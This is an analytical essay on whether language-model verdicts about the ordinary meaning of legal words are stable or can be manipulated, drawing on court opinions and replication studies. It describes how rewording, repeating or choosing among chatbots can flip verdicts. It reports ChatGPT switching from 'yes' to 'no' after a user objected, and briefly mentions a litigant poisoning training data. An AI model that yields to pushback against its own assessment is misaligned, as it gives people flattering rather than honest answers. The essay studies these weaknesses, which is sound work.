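# How stable and how manipulable are language-model judgments of ordinary meaning?

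## What ordinary meaning is, and how a model gives a verdict on it

The ordinary meaning of a legal or contractual text is what it would convey to an ordinary speaker of the language, not a specialist. Courts in the United States often have to decide the ordinary meaning of a single everyday word. In one recent case the word was "landscaping". James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's backyard. He dug a pit, laid a drain and built retaining walls of concrete block with a wooden cap. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and struck her face on the wood, and her father sued Snell. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy applied only to injuries arising from one listed activity, "Insured performs landscaping", and the policy did not define the word.

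Judge Branch (2024), writing for a federal appeals court in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, ruled for the insurer because Snell had answered "No" when the application form asked whether he built or erected playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the form part of the policy. The appeals court therefore never decided whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, though the lower court had held that it is not. Kevin Newsom, a judge on the appeal who wrote a separate concurring opinion, was less sure than the lower court and asked ChatGPT.

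Ordinary meaning matters in such disputes because most people who are bound by a rule, or who have bought a policy, are not lawyers. It matters especially in textualism, now the dominant approach on the US Supreme Court, under which judges read a statute for what its words would communicate to an ordinary or reasonable reader. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that most textualists regard this as partly a factual question about language, which evidence can therefore inform. Janeček and Sartor (2026) write in *Legal interpretation and AI* that legal systems universally recognise the ordinary-language rule, though it gives way when there is a stronger reason, such as the purpose of a provision, to read the text differently.

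Before chatbots, a judge who wanted such evidence started from intuition. After trying the dictionaries, Newsom looked at photographs of Snell's pit and felt that nothing in them was particularly "landscaping"-y, but he could not say why. A definition from Wikipedia, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land", easily covers the trampoline, while Merriam-Webster's, which focuses on altering the plant cover, hardly does. A judge can therefore pick the definition that supports a preferred outcome. Critics call this dictionary shopping, a phrase Ellen Aprill used in the title of a 1998 article on the Supreme Court, and Newsom concedes that judges rarely explain how they chose one definition over another.

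Some judges look up how writers use a word in corpora, which are large, searchable collections of text, although whoever compiles a corpus decides what goes into it. Another method is to survey ordinary speakers. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that polling 100 of them would probably be the most useful method, but few courts have the time or money to run a poll.

### Definitions, verdicts and borderline cases

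Newsom typed two questions. One was a request for a definition: "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The other was a request for a verdict, an answer on whether the term covers a given case: "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" Both are what Waldon and colleagues call direct queries, in which someone asks a chatbot outright about the meaning of a legal text. In hindsight, Newsom thought it more suitable to ask for the definition, because the model then serves as a dictionary and the judge applies the definition to the case.

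A definition leaves most of the dispute unresolved. If landscaping has to be natural, walkways and accent lights don't count. If its purpose has to be aesthetic, then regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement doesn't count either, though Newsom had once done that and was sure it was landscaping. ChatGPT's definition referred to "aesthetic or practical purposes". Without "or practical", Snell's case would be much harder, though not hopeless, because the family had wanted the trampoline in the ground partly for its looks. A small change in a definition can change what the word covers without anyone noticing, whereas a change in verdict from "yes" to "no" is easy to see and count.

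Experiments therefore tend to ask for verdicts. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method by retelling Snell's story with a contractor named John in his place and asking whether the insurance covers him, yes or no. That question is slightly wider than the meaning of one word, because the injury must also *arise from* the landscaping, which Snell and his insurer disputed as well. A "no" might therefore express doubt about the cause rather than about whether installing a trampoline is landscaping.

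Many cases have no single right verdict. The standard example in legal philosophy is H. L. A. Hart's rule "No vehicles in the park". A car is a vehicle, but competent speakers disagree about whether a bicycle is one, and none of them has misunderstood the word. When Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking whether the rule includes bicycles, the reply described "vehicle" as a fuzzy word and concluded "Often yes, but not always". This answer is reasonable, and a strict yes-or-no format would have ruled it out.

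Suppose 55 of 100 ordinary speakers said that installing a trampoline is landscaping and 45 said it is not. Reporting this as "yes" would omit the most useful finding, that the word's ordinary meaning leaves the question open. A court can use that information. In Snell's appeal, Branch was prepared to assume that "landscaping" was ambiguous and to read it in the policyholder's favour, and only the application form prevented this. The survey that Purushothama and colleagues compare their models with accordingly let people answer "can't decide", and their analysis does not assume that each case has one correct reading.

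A fluent definition can leave out a meaning used only in some regions. Newsom also asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan" and got only the sled, although Merriam-Webster records that the word can mean a stocking cap in the South and Midland of the United States.

### From a question to a "yes" or "no"

A chatbot answers a question about what counts as landscaping by using a language model, not by consulting a list. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) In an example from Waldon and colleagues, a good model gives a high probability to "early" and a low one to "crackers" after "For a long time I went to bed". The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by running the model through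 vast amounts of text and adjusting them to improve its predictions.

Given the trampoline question, the model computes probabilities for the first word of the reply. Suppose "Yes" gets 60% and "No" gets 40%. The software draws one word at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next word. If it draws "Yes", the model continues a reply that begins with "Yes", so the rest will normally read like reasons for that answer. A confident explanation therefore doesn't show that "No" was very unlikely. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so many earlier draws may have influenced its verdict.

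Two settings control the draw. The *temperature*, T, determines how strongly the software favours the more likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the odds in the example stay at 60 to 40. At T = 0.2 they become about 88 to 12, and at T = 0.1 about 98 to 2. The model's underlying probabilities are the same in all three cases. Someone who asks ten times at a low temperature and gets ten identical answers has learned which verdict the model makes more likely, but very little about how much more likely it is.

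The *random seed* is the number from which the software starts its random draws. With the same seed, model, text and settings, a researcher can in principle reproduce a reply exactly. Others can then check the run, but its reply may not be typical, since another seed might have given "No". Users of consumer chatbots often have no access to either setting, and Waldon and colleagues point out that reproducing a particular reply is practically impossible without them.

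The model receives more than the user's question. It also receives earlier messages in the conversation and a *system prompt*, which contains hidden instructions from the developer, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The developer can change these instructions without notice. In late 2025, ChatGPT also drew by default on the user's previous conversations, except in temporary chats. If a lawyer had used ChatGPT to draft Snell's brief and then asked it the trampoline question, the brief's arguments could therefore have influenced the answer.

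Finally, a model trained only to continue text does not reliably answer questions. When asked for a haiku about a football team, an older OpenAI model of this type produced what looked like the rules of a writing competition. Developers correct this with *instruction tuning*, which is further training on pairs of requests and suitable responses. They usually then train the model on ratings of rival answers. The raters reward answers that seem helpful, which may not be faithful to usage. Waldon and colleagues found an entry in a public rating dataset where a model had offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung". The annotators gave it 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness. A few bad entries like this show that a tuned model's answers about language derive partly from the opinions of a small paid group. They do not show that tuning distorts verdicts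 on words like "landscaping", which Waldon and colleagues did not measure.

Two people who ask about the trampoline can get opposite verdicts for different reasons. They may have worded the question differently, with one asking "is this landscaping?" and the other "would you agree that this is not landscaping?". The model computes its probabilities from text that includes the question, so a change in wording can shift them enough to flip the verdict. This is called prompt sensitivity. The two people may instead have put the same question to different models, whose weights, tuning and system prompts differ. Or everything may have been identical except the random draw, which is sampling variation. A single reply isn't enough to tell which of these caused the difference. The invented 60 to 40 split describes possible continuations of one text, not the share of people who would say "yes", and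 Purushothama and colleagues expressly decline to assume that such probabilities correspond directly to confidence in a judgment.

### The argument from training data and the objection from introspection

Newsom thinks the best reason to ask a model about ordinary meaning is its training data. He cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, was trained on 400 to 500 billion words, in texts ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip columns and comment threads. "Landscaping" must occur many times in those texts, in advertisements, do-it-yourself sites, news stories and blog posts. The searchable database that Merriam-Webster's editors consult holds more than 70 million words, less than a five-thousandth as much. If ordinary meaning depends on how people in general use words, a model trained on so much usage ought to provide some evidence of it.

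Some of the criticism is about the training data. Much speech never reaches the internet, and Newsom himself worries that poorer and rural communities are underrepresented. Waldon and colleagues add that this data also includes computer code, text written by other models, and the artificial exchanges used for instruction tuning. These are reasons to expect a skewed sample, though dictionaries and corpora are skewed too.

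The more serious objection, which would hold even if the data were perfect, is that a model may have learned the patterns of usage and still be unable to report them. Predicting words well in sentences about landscaping does not guarantee that a model will answer "is this landscaping?" in a way that reflects those patterns. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested this by comparing models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the same models assigned to words and sentences. A model might, for instance, give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" and yet answer wrongly when asked which is good English. Overall, the answers were a poorer guide to what the models had learned than the probabilities were, and the two agreed less the further the question departed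 from next-word prediction.

Waldon and colleagues apply the point to Snell's case. A model could assign a very low probability to "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" and still answer "yes" to the direct question. They offer this as a hypothetical and did not measure it. Measuring it would not be simple. A phrase can be improbable because the word fits badly or because few people write about trampolines, so a fair test would have to compare activities that come up about equally often.

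Later work has refined the objection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, examined 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. For pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, and they also asked the model about the sentences in eight different wordings. Both methods gave mostly correct results, but agreement between them was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also found no evidence that a model's answers tracked its own probabilities any better than those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Asking therefore measures something real, but not the knowledge the model uses to produce sentences. Models with 70 billion weights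 or more scored higher when asked than when judged by probabilities, so the older finding that asking is the inferior method does not simply carry over to large models.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), however, Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues reply that the effect depended on this training and may reflect differences between the models compared. Even in Binder and colleagues' study, the models had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would influence their answers, so it would be unwise to rely on a model's own assurance that a leading question about trampolines had not swayed it.

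None of these experiments tested whether a noun in a contract covers a disputed object, and the models are older than those now in use. The objection shows that we can't infer that a model can tell us how people use a word just because it "has read everything", but it doesn't prove the model's verdicts wrong. Purushothama and colleagues think models probably draw more on what people say about language, in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums, than on how people use it. They allow that an accurate synthesis of such opinions would still be a cheap and useful tool. Checking its accuracy requires comparing it with human answers.

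### Sensitivity is not yet manipulability

Prompt sensitivity is a property of a model, and a researcher can measure it even when nobody has a stake in the answer. Manipulability is the extent to which someone can get the verdict they want by choosing the wording, model or run. It also depends on who that person is and what everyone else gets to see.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to eight of ten fair-looking wordings of the trampoline question and "no" to the other two. If a neutral clerk draws one wording by lot, the insurer has a one-in-five chance of getting the "no" it wants. If the insurer's lawyer tries all ten and files only one, the insurer is certain to get it. This is prompt shopping, the successor to dictionary shopping. Model shopping works the same way, with ten chatbots in place of ten wordings. Requiring the lawyer to file all ten results largely removes the advantage, even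 though the model is just as sensitive to wording as before.

A lawyer can also exploit chance. If the model has an 88% chance of answering "yes" and a 12% chance of answering "no", a lawyer who asks the same question ten times, each in a new chat, will get at least one "no" about 71% of the time.

Newsom anticipated shopping among models and queries, but judged that language models are probably less vulnerable to manipulation than dictionaries, at least where the judge discloses the whole research process. That condition is important because disclosure does not make a model less sensitive; it only limits what a person can gain from the sensitivity. Selecting a result does not require bad faith, and Waldon and colleagues use "prejudiced prompting" for both deliberate and unwitting cases. A judge who stops asking once the reply matches his hunch about Snell's trampoline has selected a result,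 and if he tried only one wording, even complete disclosure will not show readers how the model responds to others.

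## What judges and parties have asked chatbots

Newsom printed his questions about landscaping and the chatbots' replies word for word in an appendix to the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), so readers can check how he interpreted the replies. (The Eleventh Circuit is the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia.) Two later cases, one from the same court and one from the District of Columbia, also record what judges asked.

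### "Landscaping"

Newsom wondered aloud, half-jokingly, what ChatGPT would think of the dispute, and a law clerk asked it to define "landscaping". The reply included paths, fences and water features as well as planting, which was close to Newsom's own understanding of the word. He was wary of accepting a definition just because he agreed with it, so he also asked about the trampoline. ChatGPT's answer began "Yes, installing an in-ground trampoline can be considered a part of landscaping". A researcher counting verdicts would score this as a "yes", although "can be considered" is weaker than "is".

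Newsom then put both questions to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard's definition was longer but similar. On the trampoline, Bard gave a broad definition of landscaping that covers it and a narrower one, about planting and maintaining vegetation, that does not. The reply ended by describing the question as a matter of opinion. Newsom wrote that both models' answers indicated that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". That is a fair reading of ChatGPT's reply but a generous one of Bard's, which equally supports the conclusion that the work might not be landscaping.

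The question also left out much of the job. In summing up, Newsom counted the pit, the retaining wall, the mat and the wooden cap as part of Snell's work, but he had asked only about "installing an in-ground trampoline". The girl had struck her face on the wood that capped the retaining wall, and Bard's definition twice gave retaining walls as an example of landscaping. If Newsom had asked whether building a retaining wall with a wooden cap is landscaping, Bard would probably have given a firmer "yes". Both questions describe the work honestly, but the one about the wall would have been better for Snell and worse for his insurer.

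The appendix contains four replies, one from each model to each question. Newsom gives neither the date of the queries nor the version of ChatGPT. The replies had no effect on the result, because he joined Branch's opinion in full and that opinion rests on the application form. The judges left open whether the trampoline was landscaping, as did one of the two programs, but Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, opened its report by contrasting AI programs that considered it landscaping with judges who believed otherwise. The insurer's lawyer told the publication that he had never before seen a judge use such a program to examine common usage.

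### "Physically restrained"

A little over three months later, Newsom asked chatbots again, this time about a phrase. Joseph Deleon had robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter. He left after about a minute and, as far as the record shows, never touched the cashier. The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges use to calculate recommended prison terms, add two levels to the score for a robbery "if any person was physically restrained". The trial judge applied the increase, and Deleon appealed.

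In *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the increase because its earlier decisions bound the judges. Under those decisions, a robber physically restrains people if he leaves them no alternative but to comply. All three judges thought this reading was wrong. Robin Rosenbaum, who wrote the main opinion, also wrote a separate one, in which she combined dictionary definitions of "physically" and "restrain" to argue that a restraint has to act on the body. Newsom agreed with her, but pointed out that combining definitions does not work for some phrases, such as "white noise", and that he knew of no reputable dictionary with an entry for "physically restrained". So he asked ChatGPT what the phrase ordinarily means, and then asked Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic.

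He asked Claude the question twice, and the second reply was shorter, with fewer examples. This worried him, because a printed dictionary does not change its entry within seconds. He also realised that he had asked both times in the same chat, so the first exchange might have influenced the second. On August 9, 2024, he therefore asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini the same question ten times each, opening a new chat every time. He used the free versions, as most judges and citizens would, and printed all thirty replies. One of his clerks also ran the question once through OpenAI's developer interface with the temperature at zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely word.

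Newsom concluded that the replies differed in style but shared a "common core". He read all of them as requiring tangible force, through either bodily contact or a device. The appendix mostly supports his reading. ChatGPT's replies vary by a sentence or two, and Claude's contain three to five numbered points. All ten of Gemini's open with the same sentence, about freedom of movement "restricted by another person or object".

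Some of the differences could matter in court, however. Four of Claude's ten replies list blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, but the other six do not, and neither does any reply from ChatGPT or Gemini. Judges have reached different results on similar facts. According to Rosenbaum's survey of the case law, the First Circuit upheld the two-level increase where robbers had pointed guns, told people not to move and blocked one victim's path, but the Fifth Circuit rejected it where one robber pointed a gun and another stood by the exit. In a case like these, a prosecutor would want to quote a Claude reply that lists blocking someone's path, and the defence would want to quote one that does not.

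The reply at temperature zero also differs more from the others than Newsom suggests. It contrasts physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological tactics", which is nearly Deleon's argument, since only a threat had kept the cashier in place. None of ChatGPT's ten replies draws that contrast, and only one of Claude's draws a similar one. Newsom reports that the zero-temperature reply "basically tracked" ChatGPT's, which is true of its opening definition but leaves out the sentence that would have helped Deleon most.

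Newsom asked the models only for definitions, so none of the thirty replies gives a verdict on whether Deleon had physically restrained the cashier. He acknowledges in a footnote that other researchers had asked for such verdicts. A prosecutor could accept most of the definitions and still argue that a gun is a device for limiting someone's movement. In Snell's case, Newsom had advised users to try different prompts and several models. Here he used several models but kept the wording of the prompt the same, so the experiment measured sampling variation and differences between models, but not the effect of changing the prompt.

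By the end he saw the variation as a virtue. He reasoned that if someone could ask every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, their answers would share a core meaning and differ in the details, as the chatbots' replies did. The resemblance is superficial, because ten replies from Claude are random draws from one model. Setting the temperature to zero would remove nearly all the variation among them, but it would not change how much human speakers agree.

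Deleon's sentence stayed at 135 months. Newsom used the chatbots' replies to support a reading he had already accepted because of Rosenbaum's argument. The court could not adopt that reading without overruling its own precedents.

### A dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (D.C. Court of Appeals, 2025), judges on opposite sides both used ChatGPT. Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for over an hour on a day when the temperature reached 98°F (37°C). A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. The prosecution had no measurement of the heat inside the car, and an animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine". On appeal, the government argued that it was common knowledge that a dog would suffer in such conditions.

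Two of the three judges disagreed and ordered an acquittal. They thought the car had been in the shade with all four windows open a few inches, so it might have been cooler than people would assume. In their view, common sense can help a court interpret evidence but cannot replace it. The third, Joshua Deahl, dissented and used ChatGPT as an indication of common knowledge. According to Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025), he noted that ChatGPT could distinguish the danger to a dog in a hot car from the danger to one outside on a cold day, and argued that a court could use similar common sense.

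The majority responded in a footnote with its own ChatGPT query. In an earlier case, the same court had held that a jury could not infer without more evidence that a stolen ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. The majority asked ChatGPT what a "pretty clean, operable" car of that model and age would have been worth, and got an estimate of $3,000 to $5,000. ChatGPT thus gave about as confident an answer on a point where the court had found the proof insufficient. This is a good argument against treating a chatbot's confidence as proof beyond reasonable doubt. It does not show that the estimate was wrong, because the earlier court had not found that the car was worth less than $1,000. The majority added that it shared Deahl's doubts about whether ChatGPT is a good proxy for common knowledge.

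The statute punishes anyone who fails to give an animal proper "protection from the weather". The judges disagreed about whether a court could infer that Cinnamon had been in danger, not about what that phrase means. The National Law Review also identifies reliance on "common sense" or "common knowledge" as a key issue. Someone with a thermometer could have measured how hot the car was, whereas whether installing a trampoline is landscaping depends on how people use the word. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether chatbots are good judges of ordinary meaning, though it does show how easily each side can find a question whose answer suits its argument.

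The third judge, John Howard, joined the majority and wrote separately about the use of AI. He praised both sides because neither had delegated the decision to ChatGPT. He worried mainly about confidentiality, because a judge who pastes briefs into a chatbot could reveal the court's deliberations before it rules. He saw no such danger here because Deahl's questions were general and hypothetical, and the majority's question concerned an old case.

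General questions protect confidentiality by leaving out details, but in this case the judges disagreed about those details, a drawback Howard does not mention. A chatbot can be right that hot cars are generally dangerous for dogs, and a court may still learn nothing about one dog in the shade with the windows down. Questions about the meaning of words have the same problem. "Is installing an in-ground trampoline landscaping?" reveals nothing about Snell, but it also leaves out his retaining wall.

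LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT* (2025) calls it unusual that both the majority and the dissent cited ChatGPT. But the result would almost certainly have been the same without it. The majority relied on precedent, and Deahl, dissenting, thought the facts alone were enough to convict.

### Who chose the prompts

In all three cases the judges and their staff asked the questions. None of the opinions records a party offering a chatbot's answer as evidence of what a word means, so none shows a party selecting its prompts. But parties have an obvious motive to do so, since litigants already pick definitions that favour them. Snell's brief, for example, supplied the broad definition from Wikipedia.

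Three opinions are a small record, and Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026), published in August, still bases its discussion of chatbots in court on Newsom's two opinions. The small number of opinions does not show that the practice is rare. Scher (2026) writes that lawyers use language models to draft briefs and contracts, and that judges increasingly use them to interpret statutes and contracts. A lawyer can ask a chatbot what a word means and argue for the reading it suggests without mentioning the chatbot. Arbitration is even harder to observe, since arbitrators usually work in private and publish few of their awards.

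Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, opposes widespread adoption for now on practical grounds, but expects the practice to become more common after Newsom's example. Deahl's dissent cites Newsom's opinion in Snell's case. The Colorado Lawyer article reports that Newsom has continued to argue for the idea in a law review article written with his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick. They distinguish the ordinary *meaning* of a text from its ordinary *understanding*, which depends on context. For example, they consider whether a teacher carrying a basket of live snails must buy tickets for them on a railway that requires tickets for animals. They think language models may be especially helpful with understanding. If they are right, the wording of a prompt matters more, because whoever writes it decides how much of the context the model receives.

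Judges' queries also raise a problem of fairness. Scher argues that relying on a language model may be an improper *ex parte* communication, which is contact about a case in the parties' absence. The argument is new and courts may not accept it, but the practical concern is sound, because a litigant who first learns of a judge's prompt from the published opinion has had no chance to answer with a different one.

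### Newsom's answer to the worry about shopping

Newsom gives two replies to the worry about prompt shopping and model shopping. His first is that lawyers and judges can already do the same with dictionaries and with the canons of interpretation (traditional rules of thumb for reading legal texts), and nobody concludes that courts should give those up. His second is that chatbots are probably less vulnerable if the questions and answers are published in full, as his were.

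He also considers whether a litigant could corrupt the training data, a particular worry when the litigant is an AI company. He thinks this would be very difficult because many models learn only from text written before a cutoff date, and a few planted documents would be lost among hundreds of billions of words. Asking several companies' models would reduce the risk further.

The first reply is a good argument against banning chatbots from interpretation. The second is weaker because it compares disclosed chatbot research with undisclosed dictionary research, and a judge could just as well list every dictionary consulted. When both are disclosed, dictionaries have the advantage because there are a limited number of them, printed entries don't change, and the other side can look up every one. The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and even the same prompt can produce a new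 answer. Newsom saw this when Claude gave him two different replies in a row, and researchers have since altered his prompts to obtain the opposite answer.

Still, because he printed all thirty replies in Deleon's case, readers can count how many of Claude's mention a blocked path and dispute his claim that only the style varied. A judge who cites one dictionary definition gives readers nothing comparable to check.

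### What the opinions leave out

A published opinion contains only the queries its author chose to report. Newsom volunteered his mistakes, and there is no reason to doubt his account. But a less candid judge could make fifty attempts and print an appendix that readers couldn't distinguish from the one in Snell's case. Readers learn even less when a judge doesn't mention using a chatbot at all. A judge who gets an unhelpful reply has little reason to mention it, and one who gets a helpful reply may prefer to cite a dictionary that supports the same reading. Howard was careful to call the opinions in Ross's case the first *published* discussion of AI in his court's decision-making, which leaves open how often its judges had used such tools before.

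We also cannot tell from the opinions whether ChatGPT would still have answered "yes" to a differently worded question about the trampoline, because Newsom never reworded either of his landscaping questions.

The models have also changed. Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini by the time Newsom's first opinion appeared. Ronald Sandgrund, who wrote the Colorado Lawyer article, informally tested various chatbots for nearly three years by asking about "Wilderness Frisbee", an obscure game with, as far as he knows, only one published description. No two replies were the same, and the errors grew worse over time. Then, in June 2026, the three leading models gave accurate and consistent answers. An obscure game is very different from an everyday word, and models that agree on its rules may still disagree about a borderline case of landscaping. But his experience suggests that a reply from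 2024 may not predict what a chatbot would answer now. Repeating Newsom's trampoline question today would test a different model, and a "no" would not mean that he recorded the earlier "yes" inaccurately.

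## Asking again, and asking in other words

Newsom asked each chatbot his trampoline question once, in one wording. Critics of the method have since asked OpenAI's models the same question more than two thousand times, in two wordings. Other researchers have run similar tests on contract clauses and on whole appeals.

### The same question a hundred times

Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who prefer corpus searches as evidence of ordinary meaning, asked ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. They report the results in *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. ChatGPT gave some version of "yes" 68 times and replied 14 times that the work could be landscaping under certain conditions. Lee and Egbert count the other 18 replies as essentially "no". But the wording they quote, "not in the traditional sense",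 allows that the work might be landscaping in a less traditional sense, and none of the replies they quote is a flat "no". An insurer's lawyer could truthfully report that 32 replies were not a "yes", while Snell's lawyer could report that at least 82 allowed that the work could be landscaping. The post came after Newsom's opinion in Deleon's case and doesn't give the version of ChatGPT or the date of the test.

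Lee and Egbert conclude that such replies are opinion and not data, because facts don't change when someone asks about them twice. That goes too far. A single reply depends on chance, but the rate of "yes" replies is a measurable property of one version of ChatGPT, and 100 runs are enough to place it between about 59% and 77%. Lee and Egbert make a better argument in a draft article quoted in *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), where they compare repeating the query to asking one person the same question over and over, which reveals nothing about how other people use the word.

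In another test they asked the question, got a "yes", told ChatGPT that they thought its answer was incorrect, and asked again. It then said "no", explaining that landscaping "typically does not" include such work. One conversation is weak evidence, because if 18% of fresh chats end in some kind of "no", a "yes" would be followed by a "no" roughly one time in six by chance, even without an objection. Ruling out chance would require repeating the conversation many times, with and without the objection. The result is still plausible, since companies tune chatbots to respond in ways that users like. A judge might easily object in the same way, since a judge with a firm hunch about trampolines is more likely to argue with a reply that contradicts it than with one that agrees.

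Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, 1,000 times, each time asking for a definition and then asking the trampoline question. They then did the same with a casual version, "whats landscaping mean?" followed by "is installing a in-ground trampoline landscaping?"

| Test | Wording | Runs | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
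| Lee and Egbert, ChatGPT (version not given) | Newsom's trampoline question | 100 | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| Grimmelmann and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Newsom's two questions | 1,000 | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Grimmelmann and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Casual version | 1,000 | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

"Yes" outnumbered "no" by about 1.6 to 1 with Newsom's wording, but "no" outnumbered "yes" by more than six to one with the casual wording. The margins of error are about three percentage points or less, so chance can't explain the difference.

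The gap between 68% "yes" in one experiment and 12.4% in the other is harder to interpret because the two teams may have used different versions of the model, and whoever sorts the replies has some discretion over answers such as "can be considered a part of landscaping".

Grimmelmann and colleagues also found one source of the variation. They asked both questions in the same conversation, so the definition became part of the input for GPT-3.5's verdict. When the definition contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the next reply fell by about 30%. When its list of examples ended with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio rose by about 71%. A reader would not treat these as different definitions of landscaping. A judge can avoid this effect by opening a new chat for each question, as Newsom later did in Deleon's case.

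### Identical prompts at temperature zero

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found that models often reply differently to an identical prompt even with the temperature at zero, where the reply ought to stay the same. They took 500 federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented and had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The names were changed because the models had almost certainly seen the originals in training. Then they asked three models from the autumn of 2024 which party should win, using the same text 20 times for each case.

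The researchers call a model unstable on a case if even one of its 20 answers names a different winner from the rest. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 53 of the 500 cases (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 252 (50.4%). The standard is strict, because a split of 19 to 1 counts the same as a split of 10 to 10, and many of the splits for GPT-4o and Gemini were close to unanimous. The unstable cases also differed from model to model. All three models were unstable on only 24 cases, though that is about twice as many as chance would produce. The researchers also ran o1 on 50 of the cases and found it unstable on 14. Some variation was to be expected, because OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1.

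Nobody outside the companies knows for certain why answers vary at temperature zero, but rounding is a likely cause. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a cloud service may spread identical requests over machines that do the sums differently. If two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the reply depends on that word. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had told the models to think step by step, which produced long replies with many points where this could happen. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to the arguments.

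Deciding who should win an appeal is a different task from judging what a word means. All three models were unstable on one free-speech case, where the answer depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. A model has to apply that test to the facts and weigh competing interests, and the judges had disagreed in all 500 cases. A question about "landscaping" involves no such balancing, and legal expertise doesn't help much with it. The reply can also be a single word, so a rounding difference has fewer chances to grow. We therefore can't infer from GPT-4o's 43% how often its verdict on a word would change. But the experiment does show that temperature zero doesn't guarantee a repeatable answer. Newsom's clerk ran the zero-temperature query in Deleon's case only once, and a second run might have given a different answer.

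### From twenty paraphrases to two thousand

To measure the effect of wording, a researcher has to change the wording while keeping the meaning, and a language model can write the variants quickly. In *Generative Interpretation*, law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2024) tried this on a small scale. They propose that courts use language models to predict what the parties to a contract meant.

Arbel and Hoffman open with the litigation after Hurricane Katrina over insurance policies that excluded damage from a "flood". Policyholders argued that the word did not cover water that had escaped through badly built levees. The appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises before it held that the word applied whatever the flood's cause, and critics still accused it of favouring insurers. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a language model is cheap and quick by comparison, and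 "good enough for many cases". Purushothama and colleagues restate this as a claim that the method need not be perfectly accurate, so long as it is harder to abuse than its rivals.

This claim compares models with dictionaries, so showing that a model's verdict changes with the wording is not enough to refute it. A critic would also have to show that dictionaries do better. None of the experiments described here measures how often a judge could reverse a verdict by choosing a different dictionary. Arbel and Hoffman don't measure it either, and their case against dictionaries rests on examples such as the Katrina litigation.

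For the paraphrase test, they asked several models 20 versions of a yes-or-no question about a contract and plotted how often each model answered "yes," which meant agreeing with the judge's reading. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that each version contributes only one random draw, which adds a lot of noise. Suppose a model had a 60% chance of answering "yes" to each version. The average count would be 12, but anything from 8 to 16 would be unremarkable, so a model unaffected by wording could still produce a chart full of mixed answers. To separate the effect of wording from chance, a researcher has to run each version many times or read the model's probabilities directly.

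Jonathan Choi, another law professor, expanded the test in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). According to Purushothama and colleagues, he generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's article, where the original test had 20. The extra paraphrases help most in finding rare wordings that reverse the verdict. If one wording in fifty did so, a set of 20 would miss them all about two times out of three, while a set of 2,000 would contain about 40.

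Choi found considerable prompt sensitivity across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output, so the whole effect is hard to attribute to one company's product or to the tuning that makes chatbots agreeable. But five disputes are very few, so Purushothama and colleagues used 138 scenarios in their experiment, with nine fixed variants of the question instead of machine paraphrases.

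### One prenuptial agreement

Another dispute that Arbel and Hoffman discuss shows how widely results can vary. The Famiglios' prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage from the wedding to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

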